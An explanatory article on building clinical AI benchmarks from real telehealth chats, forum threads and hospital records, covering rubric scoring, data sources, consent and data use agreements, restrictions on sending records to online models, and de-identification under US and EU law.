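# Building Clinical AI Benchmarks from Real Patient Conversations and Health Records

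## What a benchmark made from real clinical encounters is

A clinical benchmark is a fixed set of test cases and a fixed scoring method that researchers use to measure how well an AI model handles medical work, such as answering a patient's message or finding a fact in a hospital chart. Nearly all of these models are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take in text, and often images, and write text in response. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that benchmarks make models easy to compare because every model faces the same tasks and scoring procedure.

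Early benchmarks took their cases from medical exams, while a newer group takes them from real care, including telehealth chats, questions on public medical forums, written exchanges between family doctors and specialists, and hospital records. Broadly, the builder finds a moment when a clinician had to say or do something, hides what the clinician did, and has the model respond instead.

### From a consultation to a test case

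In an invented but ordinary consultation, a patient writes to an online clinic that the skin between two toes has been itching and peeling for three weeks, and includes a photo. A cream from the pharmacy helped, but the itch came back after the patient stopped using it. The doctor replies that it looks like athlete's foot, a fungal infection, and recommends several weeks of antifungal cream.

To make a test case from this, the builder removes anything that could identify the patient and cuts the transcript at the decision point, just before the doctor's reply. The model being tested receives the patient's messages and the photo and has to write the next reply. The test case consists of that material and a way to score the model's reply.

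Graders score an answer by comparing it with a reference standard. The doctor's own reply is the obvious candidate here. For other tasks, the standard might be a diagnosis code already in the chart or the agreed view of an expert panel. McKinney and colleagues note that such standards vary widely in rigour.

Comparing the wording of the two replies is a poor way to judge the answer. A good answer about the toes might name a different cream, or begin by asking whether the patient has diabetes, and share few words with what the doctor wrote. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 open medical benchmarks, replaced the older word-overlap scores because such scores tend to fail when two texts mean the same thing in different words.

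Many builders instead use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one case, each of which an answer can meet or fail. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has rubrics for 5,620 test cases from consultations that included patients' photos on the Chinese telehealth platform JD Health. One case, about athlete's foot, shows how specific a rubric can be. The first draft had a single 8-point criterion that covered both a long enough course of treatment and daily foot care. After a physician objected, it became two criteria: 5 points for an adequate course (two to four weeks, then another week or two once the symptoms have gone) and 3 points for at least one piece of care advice, such as keeping the feet dry.

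Suppose the rubric for the invented consultation has those two criteria and two more: 8 points for recognising a fungal infection and advising an antifungal cream, and minus 6 for telling the patient to stop using the cream as soon as the itching stops. The positive points add up to 16. A model that gets the diagnosis and the foot care right but leaves out the length of treatment earns 11 of 16, or 69%. If it also tells the patient to stop early, its score drops to 5 of 16, or 31%. MedRealMM calculates scores the same way, with a minimum score of zero.

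Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, which produced more than 100,000 answers, each with 3 to 19 criteria. That was far too many for doctors to read, so the team used an LLM judge to decide whether each answer met each criterion. The judge is a second language model that receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and returns true or false with a short explanation.

### Four kinds of material

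Exam questions are the oldest material for clinical AI benchmarks. The usual example is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question has one right answer and involves no real patient whose privacy needs protecting, so anyone can run the test cheaply. But the best models have largely mastered such questions, as Warner and colleagues report for MultiMedQA, an earlier suite. The question writer has also already done much of the clinical work by deciding which facts matter, putting them in order and leaving out most of the rest.

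Invented conversations look more like practice. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 of them. HLTH (2025) quotes the company as saying that they came from "synthetic generation and human adversarial testing", which means that language models wrote some and people trying to make models fail supplied others. Zhou and colleagues class the whole set as synthetic. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries took part, and HLTH puts the number of rubric criteria at 48,562. HealthBench's scoring therefore draws on a great deal of real medical judgement, although the patients in its questions are mostly invented. OpenAI's follow-up, HealthBench Professional (2026), contains 525 cases from real clinicians.

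Other benchmarks use a simulated patient, played by a language model or an actor working from a written profile, so that the model being tested can ask questions and get answers. Zhou and colleagues object that simulation often misses the complexity and unpredictability of real patients. They cite earlier work for this claim and did not test it themselves.

MedRealMM and two other benchmarks are built from real conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) contains 2,437 threads from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer the public, and includes patients' follow-up questions as well as their first. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adds English and Chinese cases from online medical communities every week, so that the newest cases postdate the models' training. It had 2,756 cases by the time of the paper.

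The remaining kind is the electronic health record (EHR), a care provider's digital file on a patient, with notes, results, orders and codes. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) uses real e-consults, in which a primary care doctor sends a written question to a specialist who reads the patient's record. It turns them into 100 tasks that a model must carry out inside a working record system. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRIE, a set of 508 questions about patients admitted to Stanford's hospital. The answers are scattered through each patient's earlier notes.

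In practice the four kinds overlap, so a benchmark with "real-world" in its title may be only partly real. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) used language models to turn real hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified research database, into simulated patients. LiveMedBench's software extracts the facts from a real forum thread and rewrites them as a coherent narrative, so the cases are real but most of the wording is the software's. Liu and colleagues shifted dates and changed demographic details and some clinical values in the Stanford records they used for their tasks.

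### What real material contains

Patients write differently from exam authors. Munnangi and Savage describe real questions as emotionally charged and often based on a mistaken belief about a diagnosis or a drug, with the critical detail sometimes appearing only after several messages. Zhou and colleagues add that patients write in fragments and everyday language, and sometimes contradict themselves between messages. Patients also send photos of rashes, lab reports, prescriptions, and snapshots of X-rays on a screen.

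When a real encounter leaves out important information, the right reply may be a question, so a benchmark built from such encounters can test whether a model asks for what is missing. A vignette that includes every relevant fact can't test this. In MedRealMM, on cases at the history-taking stage, the doctors on the platform scored roughly 70% and every model scored below 50%, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were recent when the study came out in mid-2026. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to models answering immediately when they should have asked a question.

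Records are also long and repetitive. The 68 patients in BRIE had a median of 400 notes each, and one had 9,319. Clinicians copy text forward from one note to the next, so a single observation may appear dozens of times, and an old finding can look new. They also use ambiguous abbreviations. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, depending on who wrote it and why. Most of a long chart is irrelevant to any one question, and a model has to find the few lines that are relevant. Cahoon and colleagues found in September 2026 that even their strongest set-up, with Claude Opus 4.7, missed about a quarter of the facts that belonged in the answer. The models seldom invented facts. When the researchers checked a sample of the models' statements against the charts, 99.2% were faithful to the record.

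Liu and colleagues chose real records because they contain combinations of diseases, irregular data and long histories that fully synthetic records typically lack.

### What it costs

The first difficulty in using real clinical encounters is protecting patients' privacy. Zhou and colleagues masked names, contact details, hospitals and exact dates in the text, and faces, barcodes and signatures in the images, then had people review every remaining case. They discarded cases where the diagnosis depended on a full-face photograph, because masking the face would have made the case unusable. Protecting privacy therefore takes labour and also affects what a benchmark covers.

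Unlike an exam, a real encounter has no answer key, only a record of what one clinician did, and sometimes not even that. In the larger collection from which Munnangi and Savage drew their benchmark, 42% of patients' questions never got a doctor's reply. Where a reply exists, it may be hurried. JD Health expects its doctors to answer within roughly 20 seconds. On a sample of 200 MedRealMM cases, the doctors' original replies scored 50% against the rubrics, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7, while doctors who had ample time and reference materials scored 60%. A benchmark that treated the original replies as perfect would therefore judge models against answers written in a hurry.

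Charts have a related problem, because two careful doctors can summarise the same history differently. Cahoon and colleagues used their question generator to write several acceptable reference answers per question, and found that grading against only one systematically underrates the models.

The last drawback is that the data is harder for others to use. MedRealMM comes with a data use agreement, a contract that sets who may use a dataset and for what. The agreement forbids any attempt to identify the patients. Warner and colleagues complain that MedHELM, a broad suite of clinical tasks, relies so heavily on proprietary datasets that outsiders can't replicate its results. Public forum posts are much easier to share, but because they are public, a model may already have been trained on them.

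Using real cases also doesn't guarantee reliable scoring. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, whose conversations are invented. LiveMedBench uses real cases, but a small language model wrote its rubrics from the forum doctors' advice, and two physicians checked a sample of 50 cases. Which benchmark is the better test depends a good deal on whether unrealistic questions or unreliable scoring is the greater concern.

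### How many evaluations use real patient data

Few evaluations have used real patient data. JAMA's *Testing and evaluation of health care applications of large language models*, a systematic review published on 15 October 2024, found that only 5% of the 519 studies it covered used data from real patient care. The rest relied on material such as exam questions, vignettes and questions written by experts. The reviewers searched PubMed and Web of Science, two large indexes of research papers, for studies from 1 January 2022 to 19 February 2024, and sorted those that qualified by data, task and several other features. GPT-4 helped with the sorting, but people made the final decisions, working from titles and abstracts and checking the methods sections only where the labels disagreed. The 5% is best read as "very few", because a study that used real records without mentioning them in the abstract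 could have been misclassified, and because the review excluded studies of tasks that combine text with images, where real patient material is probably more common.

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher share. It identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, of which 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. The 5% and 23% figures aren't directly comparable, because the two teams searched and sorted studies differently, and Chen and colleagues relied on language models for much of the work. Still, the number of studies using real patient data has almost certainly grown, since 5% of 519 is only about 26 studies. The share also depends on definitions. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of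 just 31 studies in one specialty, arrived at 32%.

The kind of material a benchmark uses seems to affect the results. Chen and colleagues also looked at 1,046 head-to-head comparisons between models and people. The models won 33%, and the outcome depended strongly on how realistic the task was.

A benchmark must provide a fixed set of cases and a scoring method that can be run again on later models, and not every study with real data does this. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a system on the records of 277 patients, sampled from a database of 2.1 million adults in north-west England, and described its failures individually. A study of this kind gives valuable evidence about the system it tests, but it need not produce a benchmark.

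New models tend to come out before studies of the previous ones are published. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the age of the newest model named in each study at publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. The models tested in MedRealMM, PhysicianBench and BRIE were newer than that at publication, but later releases have since replaced them too, so a score on any of these benchmarks means little without the model's name and a date.

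## Choosing a source and obtaining the right to use it

Builders have to weigh both what a source contains and what they may do with it. A benchmark can only test what its source kept, so if the source has no photos, builders can't restore them later. If the source's owner forbids copying, outsiders can't check the results.

Telehealth companies such as JD Health keep their patients' chats. Anyone can read the threads on public forums, including r/AskDocs, iCliniq and the Chinese medical community DXY. Hospitals have charts, e-consults, messages from patient portals (the secure websites or apps patients use to write to their own clinic), and sometimes recordings of visits. The two most important collections of charts here are MIMIC-IV, from a hospital in Boston, and STARR, Stanford's warehouse of de-identified records.

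| Source | Who is speaking | What it holds | What it lacks | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telehealth chats (JD Health) | A patient and a doctor | Messages and photos, with sender and time | Physical examination, and usually the outcome | The company and partners it chooses |
| Public forums (r/AskDocs, iCliniq, DXY) | A poster, verified doctors, sometimes bystanders | Written questions and replies | Charts, examination, outcome | Anyone, subject to the site's terms |
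| Portal messages | A patient or relative, and the clinic's staff | Messages that link to a chart | Whatever a phone call or visit settled | The hospital and researchers it approves |
| Recorded visits | A clinician, a patient, sometimes family | Everything said aloud | Whatever the clinician saw or felt in silence | Whoever had permission to record |
| E-consults | A primary care doctor and a specialist | A question, a written answer, the chart behind them | The patient's own words | The hospital and researchers it approves |
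| MIMIC-IV | Hospital staff | Tests, drugs, orders, codes, two kinds of note | Patients' messages, daily progress notes | Trained researchers who sign an agreement |
| STARR | Stanford's clinicians | De-identified charts, including notes | Care that patients received elsewhere | Researchers at Stanford |

### Chats, threads and recordings

JD Health's internet hospital handled more than 180 million consultations in 2024, or over 490,000 a day. For every message, the platform stores the content, the sender, the time, and whether it contains text, an image or both. Zhou and colleagues also had the department and the patient's age and sex. The platform strictly limits the length of each reply, which affects what its doctors write. Many of the MedRealMM team work for JD Health. A team without such a connection would have to negotiate with a company for its logs.

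Researchers had large collections of these chats well before they had a good way to judge answers to them. MedDialog, released in 2020, contains about 1.1 million text consultations in Chinese. According to Zhou and colleagues, MedDialog and similar datasets use the transcripts for next-utterance prediction, in which a model writes the next message. Researchers typically score that message by counting the words it shares with what the doctor wrote. This method marks down good answers that use different words and rewards a model for reproducing a doctor's careless reassurance.

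MedRealMM requires the same output, the doctor's next message, but differs in how the point in the conversation is chosen and how the reply is scored, so old transcripts can still be used. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes MedDialog among its 37 benchmarks and uses three language models to grade the answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity.

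Forum posts are easier to obtain, but the speakers' identities are less certain. On Reddit's r/AskDocs, moderators verify health professionals and put a label beside their names. Munnangi and Savage began with roughly 1.8 million posts from January 2015 to June 2023 and kept only exchanges between the original poster and verified professionals. The doctors' answers average about 70 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 50 words, which is half the length of the questions.

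Yan and colleagues took their cases from four sites: iCliniq, DXY, Medlive and the Student Doctor Network. They wanted sites with new discussions every week, the backing of a medical organisation or major hospital, and many verified doctors. The sites ranged from about 4,500 specialists to over 2 million registered professionals. The Student Doctor Network is largely for students and doctors talking to one another, so a "patient's question" from such a site may be a clinician's account of somebody else, with the history already organised. Yan and colleagues screened out its posts about careers and licensing exams. They also discarded any thread, from any of the sites, that needed an image, video or audio to make sense.

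Portal messages come with the same patient's chart, unlike forum posts and most telehealth chats. Much of the traffic is routine, though, so a builder who wants clinical questions has to search for them. In Bedi and colleagues' list of medical tasks, the entry for messages between patients and clinics includes refill requests, appointment requests and routing messages to the right person, alongside symptom reports and spotting urgent messages. The person writing may also be a parent or carer using the patient's account.

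A recorded visit gives the fullest account of a conversation, including the interruptions and half-finished sentences that people leave out when they type. Recordings are hard to obtain, partly because someone has to ask the patient and the clinician for permission before the appointment begins. People may also behave differently when they know they are being recorded, and a voice can identify the speaker even if no one says a name.

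### E-consults and hospital databases

E-consults are attractive material because a primary care doctor has already written down a real question and a specialist has already answered it. Liu and colleagues describe the answer as an assessment with recommended tests, treatment or referral, which the primary care doctor may or may not act on. The patient doesn't take part in the exchange. Liu and colleagues deliberately rewrote some cases as tasks for other clinical roles and settings so that the benchmark would cover more than written consultation.

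Teams without their own hospital usually choose *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024). Version 3.1 covers 364,627 patients who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2008 and 2022. It has laboratory results, cultures, prescriptions, doctors' orders, billing codes and, for intensive care, detailed charting of fluids and procedures. Its creators deliberately did not clean the data, so implausible values remain, as they would in a working hospital system. State death records extend the follow-up to one year after a patient's last discharge.

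The written notes are in a companion dataset, which consists of discharge summaries and radiology reports, according to MIT, whose researchers help run the project. A doctor writes a discharge summary after a hospital stay has ended, when the diagnosis is usually known, so a builder who wants to test a model on the first hour of an illness needs to make sure the text doesn't already contain the answer.

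The most obvious gap in MIMIC-IV is the lack of patients' own words. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* aimed to let a model ask patients about their symptoms, whether they took their medicines and how they were coping, but the structured records don't reliably contain this information. The benchmark's simulated patients therefore give answers that software wrote in advance from the records of the same admission, rather than anything real patients said.

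### Consent, waivers and signed agreements

Patients produced this material for some other purpose, so a builder needs a lawful basis for reusing it. MedRealMM relies on JD Health's user agreement, which, Zhou and colleagues say, permits secondary use of de-identified consultations for research. Such an agreement covers millions of people but is weak evidence of what any of them wanted, since someone with a painful rash is unlikely to read the terms closely or go elsewhere because of them. Patients can later ask the platform to remove a case drawn from their consultation. The team will then leave it out of future versions and note the removal in a public log, though copies that other researchers have already downloaded are harder to recall.

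Asking each patient for permission is the more respectful option, and it suits recorded visits because someone has to bring up the recording anyway. It is hardly feasible for hundreds of thousands of old hospital records. Many patients will have moved or died, and those who reply may differ from those who don't.

Hospitals therefore turn to an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US. Johnson and colleagues report that the board at Beth Israel Deaconess waived informed consent for MIMIC-IV and approved sharing the data. The recorded reasons for waiving consent for its predecessor, MIMIC-III, were that the project did not affect anyone's care and that the team had removed identifying details. Sometimes a project doesn't need a new review. Bedi and colleagues state that their use of old, de-identified Stanford records fell within guidelines the institution had already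 approved. De-identification therefore helps determine which rules apply, as well as protecting patients. The next section covers its legal standards.

A waiver lets the hospital share the records, and a data use agreement binds whoever receives them. For MIMIC-IV, MIT asks researchers to take a course on research with human subjects, become credentialed users of PhysioNet, the website that distributes the data, and sign its data use agreement. The agreement contains ten short promises. Users promise, among other things, not to try to identify anyone, to keep the data secure, to report any detail that might identify a patient, and to use the data only for lawful scientific research. Anyone who openly publishes results must also contribute the code behind them. These duties continue after the agreement ends.

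The third promise, not to share access to the data "with anyone else", causes benchmark builders the most trouble. Each person signs individually, so a doctor recruited to write rubrics or grade answers also needs credentials if the work involves reading the records, which makes assembling a panel slower.

The restrictions also apply to test sets built from the data. Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), researchers should treat anything they derive from MIMIC as sensitive and, if they share it, do so on PhysioNet under the same agreement. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) shared the test set for *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* this way, and credentialed users can download it from PhysioNet or rebuild it from MIMIC-IV with published code. By contrast, Liu and colleagues altered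 Stanford's STARR records further and then released PhysicianBench openly, with each patient's record already loaded into a small self-contained copy of a hospital system. How widely a benchmark can be shared therefore depends as much on the institution that supplied the records as on the records themselves.

Since 2025, access has also depended on the researcher's country. PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) announced that the site now blocks certain controlled datasets for users in, or affiliated with institutions in, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. PhysioNet did this to comply with a US Justice Department rule on bulk transfers of sensitive personal data, which the department began to enforce fully in July 2025. UCSF's *Department of Justice (DOJ) Executive Order 14117*, guidance for the university's own staff, warns that the rule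 applies even to anonymised and encrypted data. A team in China may therefore be unable to open a blocked test set, although a US team can still download a Chinese model with open weights and test it on the same cases.

### Whether forum posters agreed

People who post on r/AskDocs clearly accept that strangers will read their questions, but it is much less clear that they accept a research team copying those questions into a test set, grading software on them and publishing the file. The earliest posts in Munnangi and Savage's collection date from January 2015, nearly eight years before ChatGPT was released, so the people who wrote them could hardly have expected this use.

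There are decent reasons to think that using the posts is lawful or does little harm, but they don't show that anyone agreed to it. The posts are already public, most people on Reddit write under a pseudonym, and US research rules exempt many studies of publicly available information from full ethics review. Platforms also tend to claim broad rights over what their users write. But someone who describes a miscarriage is relying to some extent on obscurity, because few people will see the thread after a few days. Including the post in a benchmark takes away that obscurity. The doctors have a stake as well, because they volunteered advice to one person and it is now used as an answer key.

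Deletion is the best evidence of what a poster wants. Munnangi and Savage exclude deleted posts, and they drop a whole branch of a thread if a poster deleted the account or removed content partway through the conversation. They list this among their quality filters, but it also partly honours the poster's wishes. It doesn't help someone who deletes a post after the researchers have collected it. A builder could release only the posts' identification numbers, with a program that fetches the text, so that new users couldn't retrieve deleted posts. The test set would then shrink over time, making old and new scores harder to compare.

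The case for using forum data seems to rest mostly on public benefit and low risk, with consent playing a small part, so builders would do better to argue it on the first two grounds. They also need to read each site's terms on automated copying. A poster might not mind being included while the company that runs the site objects, or the reverse.

### Why restricted records stay away from online models

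Many of the strongest models run only on servers that their developer or a cloud company controls. To test one, a researcher sends each case to those servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. With MIMIC, this gives a patient's record to a company that never signed the agreement. The company may store the prompt for a while, and its staff may read prompts that its abuse filters flag.

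PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) said that the data use agreement prohibits sending MIMIC data through the APIs of such services or pasting it into ChatGPT. It suggested four commercial services with suitable protections: OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini on Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude. Researchers using Azure had to opt out of human review, because MIMIC users have no right to let Microsoft process the records for abuse detection.

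By September 2025 the advice had become stricter. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends running models locally and endorses no outside service. Researchers who still use a cloud service must verify that it retains no data, doesn't train on the data and allows no human review. PhysioNet warns that a service promising "zero data retention" may still keep data through internal logging or caching, and it tells researchers not to use any service whose practices they can't fully verify.

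The notice is slightly confusing because it repeats the ban on sending data through APIs and then sets conditions for doing so. Presumably, a service that keeps no data and lets nobody view it is treated like a computer the researcher rents, while one that keeps a copy is treated as a third party. The researcher is responsible either way, but has little means of inspecting a cloud company's caches.

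In practice, the contract and the settings matter more than the model. Columbia University's medical centre (CUIMC), for example, has approved the enterprise editions of Google Gemini supplied by its own IT department for sensitive data, but not the Gemini that comes with the university's ordinary Google accounts.

Evaluators have found several ways around the problem. The simplest is to download a model with open weights and run it on their own machines, but this requires powerful hardware and rules out the leading closed models. Bedi and colleagues tried small models outside the cloud, but the long patient histories in some benchmarks needed more memory than their machines had, so they tested those models only on the publicly accessible sets. For the nine larger models in their main comparison, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they used a private cloud environment that met US health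 privacy rules. They estimated the cost at $805 to $1,850 per model, at May 2025 prices.

The other ways around this depend on who controls the data. Liu and colleagues altered their records until they could release them, so anyone can now send PhysicianBench's tasks to any provider. A company that owns its logs can set its own terms. Zhou and colleagues tested the closed models on MedRealMM through the developers' ordinary APIs, using de-identified cases. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to mask the conversations, which meant the model had to process the unmasked text. A builder who does the same needs the right to share unmasked conversations with the model's provider.

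### What outsiders can reproduce

MedHELM shows how these restrictions affect everyone else. Of its 37 benchmarks, Bedi and colleagues count 16 as public, 7 as gated (users need approval), and 14 as private.

With a public set, anyone can rerun the whole test, read the individual answers and argue with the answer key. A gated set allows the same once the approval comes through, at least for people who qualify. This kind of access is more than a courtesy to other researchers. In one benchmark made from MIMIC radiology reports, Bedi and colleagues found that some reference answers contained facts from the patient's chart that the model had never received. A credentialed outsider who reads the cases could discover the same flaw and measure how much it matters. (In this instance the model rankings didn't change when they set the doubtful answers aside.)

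Nobody outside can do that with the private sets. A researcher can submit a model through MedHELM's public code repository, and the team runs it in its secure environment and posts the score. The researcher can then compare the score with those of other models on the leaderboard, but cannot check the cases or the answer key. This is essentially the complaint from Warner and colleagues mentioned in the previous section.

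Yet much of the new material is in the private sets. Bedi and colleagues built 13 new benchmarks, 12 of them from health records, and worked with Stanford's hospital on administrative jobs, such as sorting referrals, for which no dataset existed. Other partnerships provided mental health counselling from India and care plans from Nigeria. Full openness would probably have meant leaving most of this out. The sets were kept closed partly because of privacy law and partly to keep them out of models' training data. If a model does well on the public sets and badly on the private ones, there is reason to suspect it was trained on the public ones. MIMIC-IV's maintainers took a similar precaution in November 2022, when they withdrew 15,748 patients from the database to keep as an internal test set.

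A builder with enough resources might copy this mix of a public portion that others can examine in detail and a private portion used to check the public scores. The two portions need to be similar, or a gap between their scores could simply mean that one is harder.

### A worked choice for an urgent care chatbot

Suppose a team has built a chatbot for an urgent care service. When people write in with a sudden problem, it asks questions and then advises them to manage at home, see someone that day or go to an emergency department. The team wants a few hundred real cases and is considering MIMIC-IV, r/AskDocs and a telehealth company's chat logs.

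MIMIC-IV includes people who went home as well as people who were very ill, since 141,175 of its patients were seen only in the emergency department and never admitted. It also records who needed a hospital bed and who died within the year, which is about as close as any source comes to showing whose problem was truly urgent. But everyone in it had already decided to go to hospital, which is the decision the chatbot is meant to help with. The team would have to invent the opening message, so it would be testing its chatbot on a language model's imitation of how a frightened person writes. If the chatbot runs on a commercial model, PhysioNet's conditions apply as well. A company checking its own product would also need to ask whether that counts as scientific research under the agreement.

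The forum threads are available immediately and include the patients' own words and a verified doctor's view. Emergencies are probably scarce, since a person with crushing chest pain is more likely to call an ambulance than to wait for a reply on Reddit. The team would rarely learn what happened to the patients. It would also have to settle the questions about consent and site terms, and accept that the threads may be in the model's training data.

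Telehealth chats fit best because patients write to a service hoping for quick advice, often with a photo, and a doctor has to decide what they should do next. The team will need a contract with the telehealth company. Before signing, it should ask whether the patients' user agreement covers research by outsiders, whether de-identified chats can leave the company's servers, whether the chatbot's model provider may receive them, and whether the team can publish any of the cases. If the provider can't receive the chats, the team can't use them to test this chatbot unless the company can host the test itself.

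The team should also ask for short conversations. Zhou and colleagues dropped chats of fewer than five turns, which is sensible for a benchmark about complicated consultations. But in urgent care, a two-message exchange that ends with "go to hospital now" may be the most important case in the set.

If the answers to those questions are good enough, the team should build the test from telehealth chats, and practise on forum threads while the lawyers negotiate. MIMIC-IV can still help the team check that its cases include the serious conditions seen in emergency patients. A credentialed member can count those conditions among patients who came through the emergency department, working on a local machine and without showing any record to a model. If no telehealth company agrees, the team can use the forum threads as the test set and have a panel of doctors judge how urgent each case is. It should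 then describe the result as a test of advice on written health questions, because the threads would contain too few emergencies to show that the chatbot is safe for urgent care.

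## Removing identifying details from conversations, images and records

A team with the right to use a set of consultations still has to remove whatever identifies the patients. Names, phone numbers and record numbers are direct identifiers, because any one of them can point to a person. Age, town and a rare diagnosis are quasi-identifiers, which each fit many people but together may fit only one. Software is fairly good at finding direct identifiers. Quasi-identifiers are harder to handle, partly because a doctor often needs the same facts to give sensible advice.

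How much has to go depends on which law applies, and the American, European and Chinese rules differ.

### The two American methods

In the US, the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, sets the standard for de-identifying health data. The rule binds health insurers, most care providers and the companies that handle data for them. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains the two permitted methods, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination. The rule no longer restricts the use of data de-identified by either method.

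Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 identifiers. The table groups them as they appear in the government's online text of the regulation, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*.

| Group | What has to go | What may stay |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Those of the patient, relatives, employers and household members | Clinicians' names |
| Places | Anything smaller than a state | The first three digits of a ZIP code, if more than 20,000 people share them |
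| Dates | The day and month of any event in the patient's life or care, and ages over 89 | The year, and "90 or older" |
| Contact details | Phone and fax numbers, email, web and IP addresses | Nothing |
| Reference numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers | A code unrelated to the patient's details, if the hospital keeps the key to itself |
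| The body | Finger and voice prints, full-face photographs and similar images | Other photographs, if nothing in them is unique |
| Anything else unique | Any other number, characteristic or code that singles someone out | Details that many people share |

HHS reads the list of identifiers strictly. It counts a patient's initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number as identifiers, and the date of a blood test as a date about the patient. The same list applies to free text, where identifiers are harder to recognise. For example, "5/97" in a note could be a date or a ratio. If an intake note contains "Newark, NJ" and nobody can tell whether it means the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident, the hospital may leave it in.

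Removing all 18 identifiers isn't enough if the hospital actually knows that the remaining details could identify someone. HHS's examples include a chart that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university and a patient whose unusually large multiple birth made the news. But a hospital doesn't have "actual knowledge" just because its staff have read studies on re-identification. The test is therefore fairly easy to pass, since a builder doesn't have to try to identify anyone.

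Expert Determination requires someone with statistical expertise to conclude and document that there is only a very small risk of an "anticipated recipient" identifying a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small" and does not require the expert to hold a particular degree. Some experts put an expiry date on their approval because computing power and public data keep growing.

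The expert also has to consider earlier releases of the same data, which matters for any benchmark that its builders update. One version might give exact ages and vague locations, and another vague ages and exact locations. Each may be safe alone, but anyone who can match patients' records across the two learns both their exact ages and their exact locations.

The regulation also allows a limited data set, which drops direct identifiers but keeps full dates, towns and ZIP codes. It suits hospital charts, where the order and spacing of events matter. But it remains protected health information, so each recipient must sign a data use agreement and may use it only for research, public health or running health services. A benchmark builder therefore can't post it on an open website.

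HHS acknowledges that even when either de-identification method is properly applied, the risk of identification is "not zero". HIPAA doesn't cover everyone who holds health information. Reddit isn't a care provider or an insurer, so someone building a benchmark from its forum posts can usually ignore the 18 identifiers without violating HIPAA itself.

### Pseudonymised and anonymous data in Europe

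The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes pseudonymised data from anonymous data. A hospital that replaces each patient's name with a study number, and locks the list matching names to numbers in another office, has pseudonymised its records. Data is anonymous only if it doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person, according to *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The distinction matters because the GDPR doesn't apply to information that isn't personal data, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*.

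The hard question is who must be unable to identify the person. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed it in September 2025 in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually known as EDPS v SRB. The case concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had collected from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed bank. The SRB passed some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that nobody had told them about this.

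The Court held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone who holds it. A comment might not be personal data for Deloitte if Deloitte had no realistic way to find out who wrote it. The agency still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify people at the time of collection.

The Court also held that a personal opinion is by its nature closely linked to the person who expresses it. By that reasoning, a doctor's written advice probably relates to the doctor as well as the patient. European benchmark builders therefore have more reason than American ones to remove clinicians' names.

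The case was about the regulation for the EU's own institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that it also matters for the GDPR, since the two laws define personal data and pseudonymisation identically. The draft guidelines of July 2026 adopt the same approach. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that in practice, one dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another.

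The rules may still change. Comments on the draft were due by the end of October 2026. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports on a September proposal to amend the GDPR itself, so that pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.

Whether a benchmark's data is anonymous therefore depends partly on who receives it. A university that receives coded charts under contract, without the key, may well be holding anonymous data. If the builder puts the same charts on the open web, the recipients include the patient's employer and relatives, and the hospital that still has the key. It is much harder to show that none of them could reasonably identify anyone, so releasing European cases under a signed agreement is probably easier to defend than offering them as an open download.

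Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically, because AI may make re-identification easier over time.

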